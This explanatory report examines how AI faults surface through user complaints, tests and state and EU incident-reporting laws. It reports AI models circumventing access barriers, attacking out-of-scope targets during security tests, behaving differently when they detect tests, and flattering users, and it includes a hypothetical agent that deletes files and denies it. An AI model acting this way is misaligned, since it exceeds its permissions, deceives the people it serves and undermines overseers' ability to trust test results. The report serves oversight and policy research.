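A worse score doesn't automatically stop a release. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.770 on difficult prompts about harassment, down from its predecessor's 0.836, and 0.802 on those about hate, down from 0.897. (Higher scores are better.) OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's pre-launch tests had found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI never said that every decline would block a launch, so these releases don't break the promise, but they do show that it means little without a published threshold.

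GPT-6 Astra provides better evidence that behaviour can now hold a model back. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. But OpenAI took these steps after a security incident and a large increase in hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat testers who said a model felt too flattering. Outsiders also see mainly the models OpenAI releases, and can't count any it has held back. OpenAI could make the promise checkable by publishing its thresholds in advance and reporting each time a model missed one.

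### How tests built from complaints go wrong

#### Testing only for the last complaint

OpenAI's system cards include tests made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with deployment simulation, which used ordinary conversations, in 13 cases where the rate of a fault had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, about as many as expected by chance, while the simulation did so in 12. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because prompts that made the previous model misbehave mostly reveal that model's weaknesses.

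A test can also stay too close to one incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company gave models extremely hard security tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI then tested Astra on different security tasks, in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Still, as OpenAI itself warned, Astra's score of zero on the first test did not mean it would respect limits in general.

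Fixing one complaint can cause the opposite one. In late 2025, Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in 10%. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have preferred Haiku 4.5 and missed this problem. Each test therefore needs cases where the opposite behaviour is correct, such as the ten variants in which the invoice agent's tests really do pass.

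#### Training on the test

If the developer trains the invoice agent on the same variants used to evaluate it, the agent may learn to admit that it couldn't run the tests whenever a package is missing, but still make false claims in situations those variants don't cover. The 20 hidden variants would reveal this. The agent has mostly learned to handle the specific variants it trained on if it fails 1% of them and 12% of the hidden ones.

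A developer can also write a test after training has finished, as OpenAI did to measure whether agents respect warnings and access barriers. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Developers may also need to replace old tests. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, OpenAI was concerned that the material had been in the model's training data, and built a new version from 20 newer security flaws.

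Even a hidden test is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour if the model can recognise it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of conversations and tasks as real use or tests. It identified about 99% or more of the traditional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The developer should therefore measure the model's behaviour in real use again after release. If the invoice agent still makes false claims in 6 sessions out of 10,000, the fix has failed, whatever the test score.

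#### Serving the loudest customers

A developer should prioritise faults by estimating how many sessions each one affects and how much damage it does, rather than by counting complaints. If 400 programmers at one large company complained about untidy comments in their code, while six people reported false claims about tests, counting complaints would put the comments first.

Complaints also come mainly from people who dislike the current setting. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort after users complained that Claude sometimes thought for too long. Users who were happy to wait for better answers had no reason to complain until Anthropic made the change.

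Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that Claude was sycophantic most often in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic prioritised relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Prioritising by volume is fairer than counting complaints, but a fault that affects only speakers of one language would rarely come first. Severe faults should take priority even when they affect few people.

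Measurements of real use also leave out some customers. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and Anthropic excluded its Team and Enterprise customers from its 2026 pilot. If a fault appears only in a company's private setup, a complaint from that company may be the only evidence the developer gets.

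## Giving user reports a place in regulation

When users complain to a developer, the developer usually decides whether to investigate and whether to publish what it finds. By contrast, medicines regulators collect reports of side effects themselves, from patients as well as doctors.

### What patients add to doctors' reports

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in the 1960s, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Patients, carers, health professionals and drug companies can use it to report suspected side effects, according to *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, publishes the reports for each active ingredient, with the year, the severity and the type of person who reported. It also publishes guidance on interpreting them, since a report does not prove that the drug caused the reaction.

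*Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of 5,180 Yellow Card reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals, sent between October 2005 and September 2007. The patients' reports typically listed more suspected reactions and described them in more detail. The proportion of serious reports was similar in both groups, which is evidence against the worry that patients mainly report trivial complaints. The two groups also reported different drugs and reactions, so patients were not just repeating what health professionals had sent.

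*The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in the Safety Monitoring Process* cites a literature review that found about 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports, and 5.6% to 66% were missing from medical records. These percentages don't show how many of the extra reactions were caused by the drugs.

The scheme's main weakness, as usual with voluntary reports, is that a raw count doesn't show how common a side effect is. According to *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*, reporting has risen steadily, probably in part because more people know about the scheme. Publicity can also cause a sudden surge in reports, as it did with New Zealand's thyroid tablets.

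Patients may also not know about a scheme, or may hear nothing after using it. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* summarises two Canadian studies. In one, consumers sent 57,045 of 198,781 reports between 2000 and 2014. In the other, only two of the 15 patients interviewed had used the national reporting system. Patients were unsure which symptoms their drugs had caused, and complained that nobody followed up their reports. Fifteen is a small sample, but *Factors that influence patient and public adverse drug reaction reporting*, a systematic review, found that the largest interview studies on this subject had only 78 participants.

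A Yellow Card scheme for AI would be harder to run than the one for medicines. A patient can read the brand and batch number on a packet, but a user often can't tell which version of a model answered. French researchers could check complaints about thyroid tablets against national health records. The equivalent records for AI are the developers' logs, so a regulator needs access to them.

### California's channel for the public

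California has had a channel for public reports about AI since 1 January 2026, when *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect. The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer or any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must include the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

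Few events that users see would qualify. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

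A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

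The third item in the list has the lowest threshold, since one injury is enough. If an AI agent ignored an order to stop a machine and someone broke an arm, the event would probably qualify. An agent that kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop would not qualify, because nobody was hurt. Deceiving a user also doesn't count as deceiving the developer.

Cal OES must review the reports that developers send, but it only "may review" those from the public. Its annual report to the governor and legislature will cover only incidents it has reviewed, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public would have no record of a user's report that nobody opened. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies of incident reports that legislators receive may have parts removed to protect trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*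 criticises the high threshold for harm and says it is unclear what will follow from a report.

SB 53 does much more for some of a developer's own staff than for other people who report problems. Large developers must let employees who work on safety risks raise serious concerns anonymously, and must update them every month on the investigation. A developer must publish a way for everyone else to contact it, but doesn't have to reply.

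Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites the public to report incidents confidentially through its portal but does not list the number of reports received. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's register entry for it listed no filing as of August 2026. It is therefore not publicly known whether any ordinary user has sent a report or whether an official has read one.

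### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's system, but neither law is in force yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

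New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a critical safety incident the same way California does. Both also require a channel for public reports but do not require officials to review them.

The new laws give developers less time to report incidents. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A user's complete log of a qualifying event could therefore start the reporting period, but a vague complaint probably would not.

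From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor will check the published safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could reasonably ask what happens to users' reports, but the law doesn't specifically require this.

The three states will review their laws differently. California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites individuals to comment. That review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, officials can use the annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the law, including a lower threshold.

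### Complaints and serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm and gives users a right to complain. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026.

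A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. A company that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in another adequate way. In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute republishes, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. Developers have two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health (explicitly including mental health), property or the environment. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

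Developers that sign the code also agree to monitor their models after release. The code's suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums. Developers must consider these methods but needn't use them all. They do agree to look for serious incidents in sources such as social media posts, and to tell users about any direct channels for reporting such incidents.

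Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, allows anyone to complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The complaint doesn't have to involve a minimum level of harm, and authorities must take it into account in their work.

Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 made the AI Office the sole authority for most products made by the developer of the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the AI Office can demand information after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation. It can also inspect companies and order them to explain their systems and keep relevant data. An AI version of the Yellow Card would need this access to records.

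The same amendments delayed many of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new start date for one large group is 2 December 2027.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Developer's deadline for reporting | Route for the public | First official summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Portal open, number of reports unpublished | Due 1 January 2027 |
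| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Channel required | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Channel required | By 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code | Complaint about a breach of the Act | AI Office publishes decisions against companies |

### Three sample reports

Three invented reports show how these rules would work in practice. In each, the model is large enough for all four laws to apply.

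| Report | Critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois? | Serious incident under the EU code? | Grounds for an EU complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding model has got worse since Tuesday | No | No | Probably not |
| An agent deleted a user's files and denied it | No | Only if the loss was serious | Possibly, if the user can identify a breach |
| A model praised a distressed user's plan to stop taking medication | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it seriously harmed the user's health | Possibly, under the ban on harmful manipulation |

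#### The drop in coding quality

The programmer could fill in California's form but couldn't give a reason why the event qualifies. An EU complaint would probably fail too, because the AI Act doesn't entitle customers to a product that stays as good as it was. The programmer may have rights under consumer law, but as far as AI regulation is concerned, the report should go to the developer. That is reasonable for most quality complaints, since the developer can fix the fault and a regulator usually can't.

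The answer could change if the fault had serious consequences. If the coding model's errors shut down a hospital's computers, the developer might have to report the incident to the AI Office within two days.

#### The deleted files

This report describes the behaviour that worries safety researchers, but none of the three American laws would treat it as an incident. The agent deceived its user, not its developer, and nobody was hurt. American law counts damage to intangible property such as data, but only if it exceeds $1 billion. Most of the incidents collected by the Loss of Control Observatory would fail to qualify for the same reasons.

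In Europe, whether the loss must be reported depends on what was in the folder. The code's reporting rule sets no minimum sum for serious harm to property, so losing a company's only copy of its accounts might qualify, but losing a day's notes would not. The agent's denial would not change the deadline, though it might make the loss worse by delaying the user's attempt to recover the files.

Many similar reports could still reach the AI Office indirectly. Developers that sign the code must use what they learn from monitoring to decide whether to update the risk report they gave the AI Office before release. When they report a serious incident, they must include any related pattern they have found, such as data on near misses. Fifty small deletions might therefore appear in an official document, but perhaps only after another deletion had caused serious harm.

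#### The distressed user

Suppose the user stops taking the medication and spends a week in hospital. A developer that follows the EU code would have 15 days to report this once it knew or reasonably suspected that the model had contributed. If the user died, the developer would have 10 days. But it might never find out unless the user, a relative or a doctor told it, so a reporting channel for people other than the account holder would be useful.

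Under the American state laws, someone could argue that the developer had lost control of the model and that this caused an injury. The laws don't define "loss of control", but the term is hard to apply to a model that flatters people because of its training. As introduced, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would let the public report safety incidents involving chatbots as well as frontier models.

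The user might also file an EU complaint, since the AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm. They would have to connect what happened to that ban, which is difficult for someone who has seen only their own conversation. If the model praised a bad plan and the user ignored the advice, none of the four laws would require the developer to report it. Yet a regulator would ideally learn about a fault like the one in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 from such cases, before anyone was harmed.

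### Incident databases

Reports that fall below the legal thresholds can still go to voluntary databases. The AI Incident Database accepts suggestions from anyone, and its editors decide what to add. The database relies on published accounts, so a user with only a private log would normally have to post it or interest a journalist first. The OECD's monitor is even less useful to someone whose case has had no news coverage.

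Both are better suited to research on known incidents than to checking new ones. They can help a policymaker see which kinds of harm reach the press, or find earlier cases that resemble a new complaint. But neither can require a developer to produce a log, and a story may enter the database before anyone has established what caused the incident. A user who wants to know the cause needs help from someone with access to the developer's records.

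### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies gave outside organisations that kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

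These assessors could check claims that no outsider can. With permission, an assessor could open the session a user had reported, read the full log, and see which version and system prompt were in use. The assessor could also compare the date of a complaint about quality with the developer's release records. An assessor who could see the server load and the thinking on each turn might have settled within days whether Anthropic was rationing Claude's thinking in spring 2026.

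But six people could check only a small fraction of the complaints. The Codex team alone was sorting through more than 100 reports a day in autumn 2025. Assessors would use their time better by checking a random sample, along with the most serious cases. If they checked 100 randomly chosen reports every three months, they could estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of reports was accurate. They could also check whether the developer had wrongly closed any of them.

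OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so they could check users' complaints only if that scope included them. Both arrangements also depend on the companies' cooperation, and an assessor who embarrassed a company might reasonably worry about not being invited back. Illinois has dealt with part of this problem for its audits by banning financial interests between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. Similar terms would make embedded assessors more credible.

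An advantage of METR's presence at both companies is that the same people could look for the same fault in both developers' models. But a mistake in METR's methods could also affect what the public learns about both.

### The case for an independent body

An independent body could receive reports directly from users, pass them to developers and check some of their replies. The best argument for this is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that confirms a fault may lose customers or have to compensate them, and it alone decides when to publish. Anthropic's first response in spring 2026 suggested to many users that they were to blame. Users who had also reported to an independent body could have asked it to check that response.

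A single recipient could also notice faults that affect several companies. If a popular coding tool corrupted files when used with any of three developers' models, each developer might receive a few puzzling reports and close them. A single recipient would see that all the reports mentioned the same tool. FLARE-AI can't look for such patterns, because it doesn't store reports.

Finally, a separate body could collect reports of the near misses that current American laws don't cover. Aviation safety works partly this way, since pilots report mistakes that hurt nobody. If regulators waited for an injury or a billion dollars of damage, they would have very few cases, mostly disasters, to learn from.

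### The case against it

#### Cost

If a billion people use chatbots and one in 10,000 files a report each year, the body would receive 100,000 reports a year. Reading each for half an hour would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. If one report in 20 then needed a day's detailed checking, that would take another 23 staff. At $150,000 each, these 53 people would cost about $8 million a year.

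Large developers could easily pay for this. New York will charge them for the cost of running the RAISE Act, and a similar levy could fund the new body. Finding staff may be harder. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that competition for such specialists was extremely strong. A new body might hire people away from offices that already have legal powers.

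#### False alarms

If half of the 5,000 reports checked in detail each year were wrong, developers would have to deal with 2,500 false alarms. Published totals could also mislead people, just as Yellow Card totals would mislead anyone who treated every report as a proven side effect. The body should publish confirmed faults separately from unconfirmed reports, and ask developers for the number of sessions so it can calculate rates.

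Developers might respond to scrutiny by admitting less. To reduce this risk, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An independent body could adopt the same rule and give developers a week or two to reply before publishing anything about them.

#### Organised campaigns

One researcher's collection included 6,270 accounts involved in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. If each had filed one report, those reports would have outnumbered all the pathis reports in the two-year Yellow Card comparison. A rival company could also pay people to invent faults, which would be harder to detect than a campaign organised under a public hashtag.

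The body could limit the damage by asking for a session identifier and having the developer or an embedded assessor confirm that the session exists. It should group reports that make the same claim and check a random sample, so that sending more reports doesn't get a claim more attention. It shouldn't discard a report just because it came from a campaign, since some of GPT-4o's supporters were right that ChatGPT had moved their conversations to another model.

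#### Duplication and privacy

Developers already receive most complaints and can act on them faster than a public body could. A stray-character bug needs an engineer the same day, and sending it through a public body first would delay the fix. Users should send such reports to the developer and, if they wish, copy the public body. The body would also hold transcripts full of private information, making it an attractive target for hackers. It could reduce that risk by storing only a description and a session identifier, and leaving the transcript with the developer under an order not to delete it.

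### A narrower proposal

These objections are much stronger against a general complaints office than against a small body that deals with three kinds of report: agents that deceive their users, agents that take damaging actions without permission, and models that endanger vulnerable people. Developers would still handle ordinary complaints about quality, unless a developer repeatedly denied a fault that users could document.

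In the EU, the AI Office could take on this work under its existing powers if it accepted reports from people who can't name the rule a company has broken. The American states could start by reading every report the public sends, which their laws already permit. They would need new legislation to lower the threshold for an incident or to require developers to answer.

A one-year trial would show whether such a body was worth its cost. The body should record each fault it confirmed and whether the developer already knew about it. If developers had missed almost none of the faults, their own channels would probably be enough. If they had missed a share close to the 11% to 35% found in medicine, regulators would miss a lot by not reading users' reports.
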